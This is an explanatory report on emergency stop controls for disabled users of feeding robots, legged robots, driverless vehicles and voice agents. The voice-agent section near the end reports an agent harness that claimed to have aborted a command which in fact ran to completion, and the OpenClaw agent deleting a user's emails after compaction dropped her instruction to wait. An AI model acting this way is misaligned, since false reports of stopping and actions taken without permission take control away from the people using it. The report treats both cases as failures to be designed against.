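The lack of false activations is weak evidence of accuracy, because very few movements of any kind passed the threshold. The setting that kept out bumps and grimaces also kept out a wince. With only four attempts, the results are compatible with a true recognition rate between about 7% and 93%. Everyone in both studies was able-bodied and winced on request, so the wouse has yet to be tested on winces caused by pain or surprise.

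Grice and colleagues later built a version that fits over ordinary glasses and holds the sensor about a millimetre from the skin. A better fit might solve the biggest problem, but they did not report a trial of it. For now, a wince detector could supplement another stop control but should not be a user's only one.

### What newer feeding and home robots offer

Two recent feeding robots use a simpler solution. The FEAST robot has three accessible buttons, including an emergency stop for the user and a stop for the experimenter. The user's button takes very little force to press and attaches with Velcro within immediate reach.

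In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues also used a standard accessibility button and mounted it where each user could reach it. Six people with motor impairments used the robot to eat a meal on a university campus, and one of them then used it for ten meals at home. People who operated the robot by voice or mouth joystick particularly needed a separate button because they could not use those controls while talking or chewing.

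Controls placed close to the user take up space the robot arm needs. At home, the stop button, mouth joystick and laptop left the arm so little room that the user sometimes described it as "threading a needle". The designer has to plan the arm's path and the button's position together.

This robot also handles a lost signal better than the wouse. A program checks 60 times a second that the stop button is connected and unpressed. The robot stops if it gets no all-clear for half a second. Unplugging the button therefore triggers a false stop instead of leaving the user without a way to stop the robot. At 25 cm per second, the arm could still travel 12.5 cm in that half-second.

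Some protection works without any action by the user. Nanavati and colleagues' robot aborts its approach to the face if it measures a force of more than 1 newton, roughly the weight of a small apple. *Design of a Breakaway Utensil Attachment for Enhanced Safety in Robot-Assisted Feeding* (Chang, Yow and colleagues, 2025) describes a plastic attachment that snaps at about 65 newtons, or the weight of about 6.6 kg. It would work even if the software failed, but that is a lot of force on someone's mouth. The team tested it with falling weights, not people, so it is best seen as a last resort.

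Gestures are less suitable for emergencies. FEAST lets users teach the robot their own gestures from a few examples. One user created two at home, holding his mouth open and keeping his head still, and each had an accuracy of 83%. That may be accurate enough for requesting a drink, but not for stopping a robot arm. When another user leaned forward, the robot mistook it for a nod and moved away too soon.

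Yang and colleagues tested their muscle-signal system for twelve days in the home of a man with quadriplegia. The robot's built-in run-stop was on its head, where a researcher or caregiver could press it but he could not. He could use a voice command to stop his muscle signals from controlling the robot. The robot's arm once touched his torso because of a control error, but he was not injured. The robot is light, and its motors stop when they meet too much resistance.

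The system does offer one promising way to stop. When the robot drove itself between rooms, it moved only while the user kept making a gesture, so he could stop it by relaxing. This is similar to an enabling switch but needs no grip. The software treats an uncertain reading as rest, so a weak signal tends to stop the robot.

For this method, the dangerous error is detecting a gesture when the user is resting. Smoothing the readings over time reduced the false positive rate from 4.2% to 0.1% for the left arm and from 8.3% to 0.5% for the right, but it also delays the stop. Someone whose muscles tighten when frightened might be unable to relax, so they would need another stop control as well.

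### When someone else holds the button

A caregiver with a stop button can help if the user's own control fails, but must first recognise that something is wrong. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes how difficult this can be. In three-day workshops, professional dancers, some of them disabled, danced in close contact with robot arms. One dancer moved an arm by hand while a second arm, beside a partner, copied its movements. Each dancer had a colleague standing by with an emergency stop button.

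During one dance, the arm swung down and lightly hit a dancer's back. The colleague had her hand over the button but did not press it. She felt uneasy, but she trusted the dancer's skill and thought the dancer was taking the risk on purpose. The dancer said afterwards that it was one of her best moments with the robot.

A more dangerous incident happened when someone played back a recording on the wrong robot. The dancer was leaning back on cushions, without their prostheses and not expecting to dance. As the arm moved in an unfamiliar way, the dancer drew in their arms and glanced at the colleague with the button. The person at the computer stood up and made a worried noise. Seven seconds later, the arm changed direction and moved quickly towards the dancer's legs. The colleague pressed the button about two seconds later, when the arm was close to the dancer's thigh.

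Two seconds is a reasonable time to respond to a sudden movement, but the dancer had shown signs of concern nine seconds before the stop, and nobody had said anything. The colleague later said she had worried about interrupting the dancer's fun and had been afraid she hadn't pressed the button properly. The safety cushions may have made it harder for the dancer to get away.

These are only two incidents, and dancers accept risks that most people eating lunch would not. But caregivers could easily hesitate for the same reasons. A few arrangements would help:

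- The user and the caregiver agree on one signal that always means "stop", and check that the user can give it during the task.
- They agree that the caregiver will stop the robot when in doubt, without having to justify it.
- The caregiver practises on the real button with the robot moving, to learn what a successful press feels and sounds like.
- The caregiver stands where they can see both the user's face and the tool, and has no other job at the time.
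- They leave space for the user to move away, or for the caregiver to move them.

If a user can work a switch to alert the caregiver, the designer should connect that switch to the robot as well. The caregiver can still use their own button.

Relying on a caregiver also takes away some of the independence the robot is meant to provide. The man who used Nanavati and colleagues' robot at home was pleased that his caregiver could do the laundry while he ate. An anxious caregiver may also stop the robot too often. Benford and colleagues deliberately avoided overprotecting the disabled dancers, and a disabled person at home should likewise have a say in which risks are acceptable.

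### Hold, release or retreat

After someone stops a robot arm, it can hold its position, release its pressure or retreat. The best choice depends on what the arm was doing. The table gives starting points based on reasoning, and a designer would need to test them on the actual robot.

| Situation | First response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The arm is close to the person but not touching them | Hold | Any further movement could cause contact |
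| The arm is pressing on the person | Release the pressure while the motors carry the arm's weight | Holding keeps up the pressure, and cutting the power may add the arm's weight |
| A spoon or fork is in the person's mouth | Release the pressure, then retreat slowly | The person may be unable to pull their head back |
| The gripper is holding a hot drink | Hold, with the gripper closed | Opening it could scald the person |
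| The robot's position sensors have failed | Brake and hold | The robot cannot tell whether a retreat is safe |

A soft arm helps only if someone can push it away. Evans could not, so his robot would have to retreat by itself or wait for a caregiver.

Retreating carries its own risk, because the robot moves when the user has asked it to stop. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* describes a robot that retreats when the user presses the on-screen stop button. The arm returns to where it began the current step, keeping the spoon level. If the user's hand blocks the return path, a second press should make the arm hold still. In FEAST, users could add extra retreats to the robot's routine, but only from arm positions that the researchers had tested.

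The robot in the 2019 feeding study also has a physical run-stop that cuts the power to its motors. Springs balance the weight of the arms so that the arms don't drop quickly. The robot's two stop controls therefore have very different effects, so a user or caregiver should see both demonstrated before the first meal.

An arm can also lose power without anyone pressing anything. The FEAST arm fell during one of the six meals, just after giving the user a drink, and again during another meal, which the researchers then abandoned. They suspected that interference between a router and a power supply had caused the voltage to drop. They reported that the robot had remained safe, but did more testing before continuing. A designer should cut the power with the arm in every position it uses, with nobody underneath, and see where it ends up.

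### Legged robots beside people who cannot step away

Cutting the power to a two-legged robot can make it fall on the person who pressed the button. A simple calculation gives an idea of the danger. If a robot 1.7 m tall toppled like a stiff pole, its head would hit the floor up to 1.7 m away. Its speed would be:

speed of the head = √(3 × acceleration due to gravity × height)

This comes to about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. A real robot would probably bend at the knees and land less hard, but a wheelchair user a metre away would still be in its path.

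The user's stop control should therefore make the robot stop approaching, regain its balance and stay standing. If there is room, the robot could then step back and lower itself into a stable sitting or kneeling position before switching off. A separate control that cuts the power at once may still be needed, for example if the robot's limbs are thrashing, but whoever uses it needs to know that the robot may fall.

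A good stop control may not be enough if the robot loses its balance while leaning over a bed. For feeding, shaving and other close work, an arm mounted on a table, wheelchair or stable wheeled base is safer because the base stays upright without power.

### Standards for care robots and humanoids

ISO 13482 is the international safety standard for personal care robots. Jenamani and colleagues classed FEAST as a "physical assistant robot" and assessed it against the 2014 edition, though their paper misprints the number as 13842. The standard requires designers to place manual controls where people can use them without physical stress. The standard also requires the robot to stop if its safety functions are not working after start-up.

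Although the robot was designed with disabled people, only the experimenter had a formal emergency stop in this assessment. The researchers counted the user's button as a protective stop, a separate safety function that also halts the robot. The assessment was their own, not a certification by an outside body.

ISO 25785-1, which was still in development in 2025, covers industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, including legged ones. UL 3300 is a North American standard for consumer and service robots. Designers need to check with ISO and UL which editions are current, because a new edition may change the stopping requirements.

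Research has not kept up with these changes either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the adaptation of key safety standards lags behind technical progress. Most of the studies were about physical safety, and fewer dealt with standards.

Several new standards for walking robots mainly cover performance. 李 (2026), in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, reports on the first international standard for legged robots, which sets out how to test them on stairs, slopes and obstacles. The standard lets buyers compare how well robots walk, but a robot that climbs stairs well may still be dangerous to stop.

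A draft Chinese government plan calls for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including some on safety, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026) reports that the first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. They cover the general framework, perception, decision-making, movement, handling objects and testing in simulation.

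These six include a recommended top speed of 0.5 m/s, about half an adult's strolling pace, when a robot is near people. This may be slow enough for someone who can step aside or press a button within a second. But if a user needs 5 seconds to activate the stop, the robot will travel 2.5 m before it begins to slow down.

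## Stopping a driverless vehicle as a passenger

Unlike someone standing next to a robot, a passenger in a driverless vehicle may be safer inside the machine than on the road. Stopping in a dangerous place can leave them in front of a lorry, but it may also be the only way out of a burning cabin. A stop control works best if the passenger indicates how urgent the stop is and the vehicle chooses where to make it. The passenger can smell smoke or see that a friend has collapsed, while the vehicle can detect the traffic behind it and the next lay-by.

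### Four requests, and when each is wrong

A passenger who reaches for a control may want any of four things.

| Request | What the vehicle does | When it helps | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the trip | Finishes the ride at a convenient place | The passenger has changed their plans | There is smoke in the cabin |
| Pull over | Leaves the traffic at the first safe place | The passenger feels sick | The first safe place is minutes away, or someone dangerous is waiting there |
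| Stop now | Brakes in its lane | The cabin is on fire, or the bridge ahead has collapsed | Fast traffic is close behind, or the vehicle is on a level crossing |
| Call a human | Connects the passenger to the operator's staff | The passenger is confused or the doors won't open | Seconds count, or the passenger cannot speak or hear |

None of the four suits a passenger under threat from someone outside the car. If a man is banging on the window at a red light, the passenger needs locked doors and a car that drives on as soon as the road is clear. Pressing "stop" would keep the car next to the man. A frightened passenger may press it anyway, because it is the only emergency control in sight.

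Illness can also make stopping the wrong choice. A passenger having a heart attack may be better off if the vehicle continues to a hospital two minutes away than if it stops on a narrow road to wait for an ambulance. Neither the passenger nor the vehicle can easily determine which is better, so another person needs to help decide while the vehicle is still moving.

One large emergency control, with "end the trip" kept among the ordinary ride settings, is simpler than four equal buttons, which would make the passenger choose between similar controls under stress. Choosing wrongly can be dangerous, as it is when drivers press the wrong pedal. When someone presses the emergency control, the vehicle begins to slow and look for a safe place to stop. At the same time it asks, aloud and on a screen, whether there is danger inside the car. A "yes" makes it stop at once if traffic allows. If nobody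 answers, it still stops at the safe place.

### What a delay costs at 50 km/h

At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers 13.9 m every second. If a passenger takes 2 seconds to find and press the control, the vehicle travels 28 m before it registers the command. A passenger who takes 10 seconds, perhaps because they are blind and new to the service, travels 139 m. Braking then adds the same distance for both:

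braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At a deceleration of 4 m/s², the braking distance is 24 m and braking takes about 3.5 seconds. The first passenger travels 52 m before stopping, and the second travels 163 m. The table gives the same calculations for two other speeds.

| Speed | Travelled in 2 s | Travelled in 10 s | Braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 17 m | 83 m | 9 m |
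| 50 km/h | 28 m | 139 m | 24 m |
| 100 km/h | 56 m | 278 m | 96 m |

Braking twice as hard from 50 km/h would shorten the stopping distance by 12 m. Making the stop control one second quicker to find shortens it by 14 m without throwing passengers forward. At 100 km/h, braking twice as hard would shorten the distance by 48 m, more than the quicker control would, but it would also give the driver behind less time to react.

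These calculations assume that the vehicle brakes as soon as it registers the command. If it first drives to a lay-by 300 m ahead, the passenger waits about 23 seconds at 50 km/h, even if the vehicle doesn't slow down until it has to. That is a reasonable wait for someone who feels sick, but a very long one in a cabin filling with smoke. Looking for a safe place can therefore delay the stop more than a badly placed button does.

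### What the industry groups recommend

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019) sets out how a driverless taxi should respond when a passenger asks for an emergency stop. The industry group's examples of emergencies are a fire in the cabin, violence between passengers, an earthquake and a bridge collapse. It recommends the following sequence:

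1. The vehicle looks for an immediately available place to stop outside the moving traffic.
2. If there is none, the vehicle makes a controlled stop in its lane, and keeps monitoring its surroundings as it does so.
3. It may switch on its hazard lights and stay where it is until someone, such as the fleet operator, allows it to continue.
4. If it may be there for a long time, it needs a way to hold itself still that doesn't depend on the vehicle keeping its power.
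5. It may warn the passengers, by text, sound or both, that other vehicles could be passing close by.

This order is sensible for most emergencies, but the consortium doesn't say how long "immediately" is, so a designer has to choose a limit. With a limit of five seconds at 50 km/h, the vehicle could use any safe place within about 70 m, and would stop in its lane if it found none. The limit could be shorter if the passenger reports a fire, and longer on a motorway.

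The consortium also recommends that the vehicle give immediate feedback, either by slowing down or by telling the passenger that it is about to stop. Slowing down is the better default because deaf and blind passengers can both feel it. It also reassures a passenger who can't tell whether the vehicle is looking for somewhere to stop or has missed the command. In November 2026, Clarkson described a Cybercab, Tesla's driverless taxi, that kept driving past places to stop, though a single account can't show how often this happens. Any vehicle that passes a gap at the kerb without explanation will look broken to the passenger, who may then try to open a door. An announcement such as "Stopping in 100 metres, on the right" would help, as long as the distance also appears on a screen.

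The consortium leaves the question of whether passengers should be able to cancel an emergency stop to further research. The answer depends on where the threat is. A passenger who has stopped the car beside an attacker on the pavement needs to cancel quickly. But if the threat is another passenger, a cancel button lets the attacker cancel the victim's stop. One solution would be to let a lone passenger cancel the stop with a separate control. If two or more people are on board, a remote operator who can see the cabin would decide. Either way, a second press of the stop control should never cancel the stop.

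A year later, a second industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, published *AVSC Best Practice for Passenger-Initiated Emergency Trip Interruption* (2020). It recommends that every driverless vehicle in a managed fleet have a passenger emergency stop, an emergency call, or both. A call button alone would satisfy this recommendation, but a passenger who cannot speak might be unable to use it, and even a fluent speaker would have to wait for an answer while the vehicle kept moving.

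The consortium's aim of building public trust helps explain why it accepts either. It argues that this trust requires giving passengers some control, but notes that the industry has not agreed how to balance that control against the risk of unexpected results in traffic. A friendly voice may reassure passengers as well as a stop button does, but in a fire they need the vehicle to stop.

ANSI's *SAE Program Publication Guides Passenger-Initiated Emergency Features for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) says that the emergency controls should be noticeably different from those for ordinary changes, such as a new route. This is good advice for disabled passengers too, if they can feel the difference by touch. Edward Straub, the consortium's executive director, compares the controls to the stop and call buttons in a lift, which people understand even though they don't drive the lift. The comparison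 works for the call button but is weaker for the stop button, because a vehicle that stops may have traffic coming up behind it, unlike a lift.

### How the deterrents shut out disabled passengers

The 2019 paper treats any use of the emergency stop outside an emergency as misuse or abuse. It defines misuse as a mistake by someone who doesn't understand the system, and abuse as a deliberate attempt to bypass its safety measures. To discourage both, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium suggests warning labels, a control that requires two motions, and careful placement. It also mentions policies like those for emergency stops on trains, which could include fines.

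The same paper asks for a stop that is "reasonably accessible and always available" to passengers, and tells developers to consider restrictions that may keep some people from using it. But it doesn't say what to do when a deterrent is what keeps them from using it. The table shows where deterrence and access are likely to conflict. Its entries are inferences from how each deterrent works, since the consortium says more research is needed on which ones are effective.

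| Deterrent | Who it may shut out | A less harmful way to prevent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Blind passengers, and people who cannot read the language | A short spoken and written explanation at the start of the ride |
| Two-motion control | People with one usable hand, a tremor or trouble remembering a sequence | One motion, on a control away from elbows and bags |
| Placement out of easy reach | Wheelchair users, short people and anyone wearing a seat belt | A control within reach of each seat and wheelchair space |
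| Fines | Anxious passengers, and people who struggle to judge whether danger is real | A fine only after a person has reviewed the case and found deliberate abuse |

Labels and two-motion controls are also poorly suited to preventing deliberate misuse. A label may correct a misunderstanding, and requiring a second motion may stop a bag from pressing the button, but a drunk passenger who wants to annoy his friends can read the label and make both motions. The second motion could, however, prevent a passenger who has had a stroke from stopping the vehicle.

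Concern about false stops is still justified, because robotaxis carry untrained passengers, including children and drunk people, and a stop in a fast lane endangers other road users.

But the consortium's own stopping sequence already reduces this danger. If the vehicle leaves traffic whenever it can, most false stops on streets with room at the kerb will only park the car and inconvenience the operator. The serious cases are on roads with nowhere to pull in, where the vehicle can brake gently and warn the traffic behind.

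According to the 2019 paper, developers may add other ways of starting an emergency stop, provided that they also include the standard feature. This could help people who can't press any built-in button. A passenger could, for example, connect their wheelchair switch to the vehicle before setting off. The vehicle should test the connection while parked and tell the passenger whether it works.

### What EU rules require

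In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) gives passengers a firmer basis for asking a driverless vehicle to stop. It sets the rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, including those that carry passengers in a defined area or on a fixed route. Point 6.3 of the performance requirements in Annex II says the system must give occupants a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the vehicle stops in the safest place it can reach. A vehicle with only a call button would meet the 2020 industry recommendation but not this rule.

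Point 6.3 doesn't specify the control's size, position or force, or whether a blind person must be able to find it, so a small icon in a menu might satisfy the wording. In the information document, the manufacturer must describe how the design protects against simple unauthorised use, but doesn't have to describe how disabled passengers will operate the controls. The industry paper also covers misuse more specifically than access.

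The rules for the manoeuvre itself are more detailed:

- **Braking.** Under point 5.1, the vehicle aims to slow down at no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder after a severe failure of the vehicle or its driving system.
- **Place.** The vehicle stops in the safest possible place, considering the surrounding traffic and the road.
- **Warning.** It must tell both the occupants and other road users that it intends to stop.
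- **Moving off.** It may leave only after its own checks, or a human operator where there is one, confirm that the cause of the stop has gone.

The rule on where to stop mentions the traffic and the road but not the inside of the vehicle, even though a fire on the back seat changes which place is safest. A passenger's burning laptop is not a severe failure of the vehicle, so it wouldn't clearly justify harder braking. Manufacturers can deal with both problems in their own designs by letting passengers report a danger in the cabin.

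Vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers have a lower acceleration limit in normal driving. Where no specific traffic rule applies, their combined horizontal acceleration in any direction must not exceed 2.4 m/s², although under the regulation an emergency may justify more. Braking at 2.4 m/s² from 50 km/h takes 40 m and 5.8 seconds, which is 16 m and 2.3 seconds more than at 4 m/s². It is unclear which of these two rates should apply when a shuttle passenger presses stop without giving a reason. The lower rate seems the better default, because a sudden stop could injure an older person standing in the aisle, and the passenger who pressed stop may only feel ill.

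The regulation also requires that, in an emergency, automatic doors unlock by themselves when it is safe and passengers have a way out of a stationary vehicle, through either the doors or an emergency exit. Automatic unlocking is dangerous for a passenger hiding from an attacker, so "safe" must take into account people outside as well as passing cars. A vehicle may not be able to judge that alone.

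A remote operator could help with that judgement. If the manufacturer's safety concept includes one, point 6.2 requires a clearly signed audiovisual link through which occupants can call them. The operator must be able to see the cabin and the surroundings, and to open a powered service door. They may not drive the vehicle, but after an emergency stop they can ask it to drive itself to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. At that speed, it takes 30 seconds to cover 50 m. This could get a wheelchair user out of a traffic lane and next to a kerb, but it is too slow to escape someone on foot.

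Staff on board may have the same powers as the remote operator. An ordinary passenger can ask the vehicle to stop, but the regulation does not give them the right to ask it to move again. Someone alone in a vehicle stopped in a dangerous place therefore depends on the vehicle's self-checks or on an operator who answers quickly.

This year's amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), does not change Annex II, so these rules still stand. It changes some definitions and the assessment rules, and adds requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. It also begins to lift the EU limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle, first for valet parking.

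The new parking rules limit the car to 30 km/h and require tests showing that a person can override or deactivate the system from both inside and outside the car. An outside control would also be useful on driverless taxis, because a bystander may be the first to notice that a passenger's coat is caught in the door. On public roads, though, it would give an attacker an easy way to stop the car.

### What the vehicle has to record

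Annex II lists 17 events that the driving system must record, from collisions to the end of a lane change, but a passenger's request to stop is not one of them. The system must log the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre and, "as appropriate", the reason for it, so a successful request may appear in the log as the reason for the stop.

A failed stop request may leave no record. If a passenger presses the button three times and the vehicle drives on, it has started no manoeuvre, so there is no event to record. An investigator would want to know about these failed requests. The list of events to record includes requests that the driving system sends to a remote operator, but it has no separate entry for a call that a passenger makes.

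The required timestamps are also too coarse to measure a short delay. They must be accurate to within one second, which is 14 m of travel at 50 km/h. A manufacturer that wants to improve its stop control should record more than the law asks for:

- when the passenger touched the control and when they let go
- which control they used, including the app or their own switch
- when the vehicle confirmed the request, began to slow and came to rest
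- whether the passenger pressed again after the confirmation
- why the vehicle rejected or delayed a request

Repeated presses of the stop button after the vehicle confirms the stop suggest that the passenger didn't notice the confirmation. If they are much more common among passengers who use a screen reader, the vehicle may be confirming stops only on a display.

### The United Nations rules of 2026

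In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved what will be the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two regulations because countries belong to two different agreements. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

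Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the countries in the 1958 agreement on 30 July 2026. It becomes law for them unless more than a fifth object within six months, by late January 2027. Even if it takes effect, it won't initially bind a country that has objected or given notice that it won't apply the regulation from that date.

NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement, including the United States, is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation. A country that finds it can't do so gives written notice of the reason. An American passenger therefore gains nothing from the regulation until the United States turns it into a national rule.

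Both texts rely more on how a manufacturer manages and demonstrates safety than on fixed tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces a report in which Japan's representative explains that the drafts rely mainly on the company's safety management system, its safety case and its monitoring of vehicles in service. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

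A manufacturer could use the safety case for a passenger stop to show that blind and one-handed passengers managed to stop the vehicle in trials, which is better evidence than compliance with a rule about button size. But if nobody asks for such trials, a company could argue that its stop control is safe because its own engineers tested it. NHTSA's outline of the draft global regulation mentions "the safety of interactions between the User and ADS" (the automated driving system), but neither it nor the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) mentions a passenger stop. Both are too short to show what the full rules require, so a manufacturer should check the provisions on users before assuming that a control approved in the EU will be enough elsewhere.

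In one table of the global regulation, a late proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" and confirms a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s². The new phrase is a little more accurate, since a car standing in a traffic lane has reduced some risks and added others. Official guidance on interpreting both regulations is still a draft, which could be adopted in March 2027 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Disability organisations can still ask that the guidance on user interactions cover passengers who cannot see, hear or reach a standard control.

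### Blind, deaf and wheelchair-using riders

Blind riders must first find the control in a vehicle they may never have been in before. Motional, which develops driverless taxis, has buttons whose shapes riders can tell apart by touch. A distinct shape helps most if the stop button is in the same place in every vehicle in the fleet. Before driving off, the vehicle could also announce where the button is and let the rider press it once for practice.

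A touchscreen is a poor substitute for a physical stop control because a blind rider can't feel where the button is on flat glass, and smoke can hide it from everyone else. Firefighters have objected to the touchscreen in the Cybercab. A phone app gives blind riders a familiar second control, but only if they are holding the phone with the stop button already on screen. If a rider spends five seconds unlocking the phone and finding the app, a vehicle moving at 50 km/h travels another 69 m.

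Blind riders also need information after the stop. If the vehicle has stopped in a traffic lane, a rider who steps out on the wrong side may walk into passing cars. The vehicle should say where it has stopped, which door faces away from the traffic and whether that door is unlocked. The 2019 industry paper lets the operator warn riders about passing vehicles by text alone, which would leave a blind rider with no warning.

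Deaf riders are at a disadvantage when the emergency control starts a call. The EU's "audiovisual" link could carry sign language or text, but the rules don't require either, and an operator who doesn't sign may simply speak. An operator who asks "Are you all right?" and gets no reply may also decide that a deaf passenger is unconscious and send an ambulance.

A few large buttons with ready-made answers, such as "I'm fine", "I'm ill", "Fire" and "Someone is threatening me", would prevent much of this confusion. They would also help passengers who have slurred speech or don't want an attacker to hear them asking for help. The labels also need a tactile or spoken version, and passengers should be able to hear the spoken version through headphones.

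Wheelchair users may have a working stop control and still be unable to get out of the vehicle. Once the chair is secured, the passenger can't move closer to a button, so one has to be within reach of the wheelchair space as well as the ordinary seats. After the stop, they may need someone to release the chair, and a ramp needs clear space beside the vehicle. An emergency window exit might satisfy the EU rule for a passenger who can climb, but someone who can't leave their chair can't use it.

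Whether a place is safe to stop depends partly on how the passenger gets out. A gap between parked cars is fine for a passenger who can step out, but it may leave no room for a wheelchair ramp. If the booking shows the rider uses a wheelchair, the vehicle should prefer a place with a level kerb and enough space, unless the stop request is about a danger inside the cabin. In a fire, the few seconds needed to reach a better place have to be weighed against the time the ramp would save. The operator should measure how long it takes to release the chair and lower the ramp when the vehicle has lost power.

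### Riders who do not respond

A passenger who is asleep or has fainted won't press a stop button, and the two can look the same on camera. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium suggests that a vehicle with suitable sensors could detect danger in the cabin and stop in its lane by itself, with fleet staff helping by audio or video. That makes sense for a fire, but it could make things worse for an unresponsive passenger. Someone who is only asleep would be left in the middle of the road, and an ambulance may have more trouble reaching someone who is unconscious.

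It would be better to escalate the response in steps. The vehicle first tries to wake the rider with sound, light and vibration, because a rider with a sensory impairment may not notice any one of these. If the rider doesn't respond, a staff member looks at the cabin and speaks to the rider while the vehicle continues to a place an ambulance can reach. If the rider still doesn't respond, the staff member calls the emergency services and gives them the vehicle's position.

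Each step needs a time limit, which should be short if the rider appears to be struggling to breathe. The end of an ordinary trip is less urgent, but the vehicle shouldn't simply wait with its doors locked, or unlock them late at night while the passenger is asleep and do nothing more. A person has to check on the rider before the service treats the trip as finished.

Riders could tell the service in advance about anything that affects how they respond, such as deafness or epilepsy. This would prevent some false alarms, but many people won't want to give a taxi company medical information, and a friend may have booked the ride. The default response therefore has to work without any information about the passenger.

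## Stopping a voice agent by speech and by other means

A voice agent holds a spoken conversation with its user, and may also place orders, make phone calls or delete files. Some of these actions can't be reversed. The most natural way to stop an agent is barge-in, where the user speaks over it and it stops talking to listen. This stops the speech, but an order the agent has begun to place may still go through, because different software handles orders.

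### What happens to a spoken "stop"

For a spoken "stop" to work fully, eight things have to happen:

1. The microphone picks up the voice. Chen (2026), in *Richard*, describes a prototype voice agent for Android phones that prefers a wired headset, then a Bluetooth one, then the phone's own microphone. A user who has put down a connected headset could be shouting at the wrong device.
2. The software removes the agent's own voice from the signal. If some of it remains, the agent may interrupt itself, a problem that Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, mention in their survey of the field. If the software removes too much, a quiet "stop" can disappear as well.
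3. A speech detector decides whether anyone is speaking. In xAI's voice service, developers can set the detector's threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, and higher values need louder audio. The default is 0.85, so a weak voice may not register.
4. The system decides whether the speech is an interruption. It could also be a cough, an "mm-hm" or a remark to someone else in the room.
5. The system works out what the person said. Some systems wait for the speaker to finish first. One of OpenAI's settings waits longer when a user trails off with "uhhm", which is polite in conversation but could delay the response to a hesitant "stop".
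6. The agent stops talking. Speech that has already reached the user's device can keep playing after the server stops producing it. On one type of connection, according to OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*, a guide for developers, the app has to stop the playback itself.
7. The agent stops acting.
8. The user learns what has stopped and what has not.

A voice agent can stop talking without recognising any of the user's words. OpenAI's service, for example, cancels the spoken response by default as soon as it detects that the user is speaking. But cancelling an order usually requires the system to understand the request, so someone with slurred speech may easily silence an agent and still be unable to stop what it is doing.

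### Silencing the agent does not halt the action

To place an order, one of OpenAI's voice models sends the details to the developer's app, and the app's code places the order. An interruption cancels the model's speech and removes the unplayed part from the conversation record, but the developer must provide a separate way to stop the app's code.

Other companies' systems make the same division. Microsoft's voice service has one command for cancelling a response and another for approving or rejecting the use of a tool. Google's service goes a little further and can send the app a list of actions to cancel when a user interrupts, according to pub.dev's *LiveServerToolCallCancellation class*. If those actions have already had effects, the app "may attempt to undo" them, but the developer has to write the code to do so.

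A tool the agent is using may also keep running after the user stops the agent. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools, a tool may ignore a request to cancel if it has finished the work or cannot cancel it. A slow network can also deliver the request too late. The standard advises the agent's software to ignore any reply that arrives after it has cancelled, so an app that follows this advice could discard the message showing that a payment went through.

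A system can report a stop that has not happened. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test of a harness, the software that runs an AI model and carries out its commands. Researchers interrupted it in the middle of a 30-second command. In all three attempts, it immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end and took effect. The test covered only one harness in one mode of use. A user who saw that message would have had no reason to look for another way to stop the command.

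What a stop can achieve depends on how far the action has got. The table gives a reasonable response at each stage.

| Action | Not yet started | Under way | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying something | Discard the order | Ask the shop to cancel, then check the order | Cancel or return it, if the shop allows |
| Phoning someone | Do not dial | Hang up | Call back and correct what the agent said |
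| Deleting emails | Discard the command | Stop before the next email | Restore them from the bin |
| Sending a message | Discard it | Often too late | Send a correction |

An action is easiest to stop before it starts, so a short wait before anything irreversible gives slower users more time. This wait matters more as agents become quicker. Xu and colleagues describe systems that begin preparing an action while the user is still speaking, and so may act on a sentence the user is about to correct. *RASSG* (2026), a paper on withdrawing such early actions, describes an earlier system that can change or remove unfinished commands and holds sensitive ones until the user confirms them. Asking for confirmation is good protection before a purchase, but not before a stop.

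An app can also pause before it recognizes what the user said. If the user makes any sound during a purchase, the app can hold back the next irreversible step while it works out what the user meant. A cough would delay the purchase by a few seconds, but a person whose "stop" the system can't understand would have more time to press a button.

### The OpenClaw emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, could not stop an AI agent from deleting her email. She had connected the agent, an open-source program called OpenClaw, to her inbox. She typed her commands, so speech recognition did not cause the failure.

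Yue had told the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large, according to her account quoted in Willison (2026), that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens its record of the conversation to fit the model's limited memory. Compaction removed her instruction to wait.

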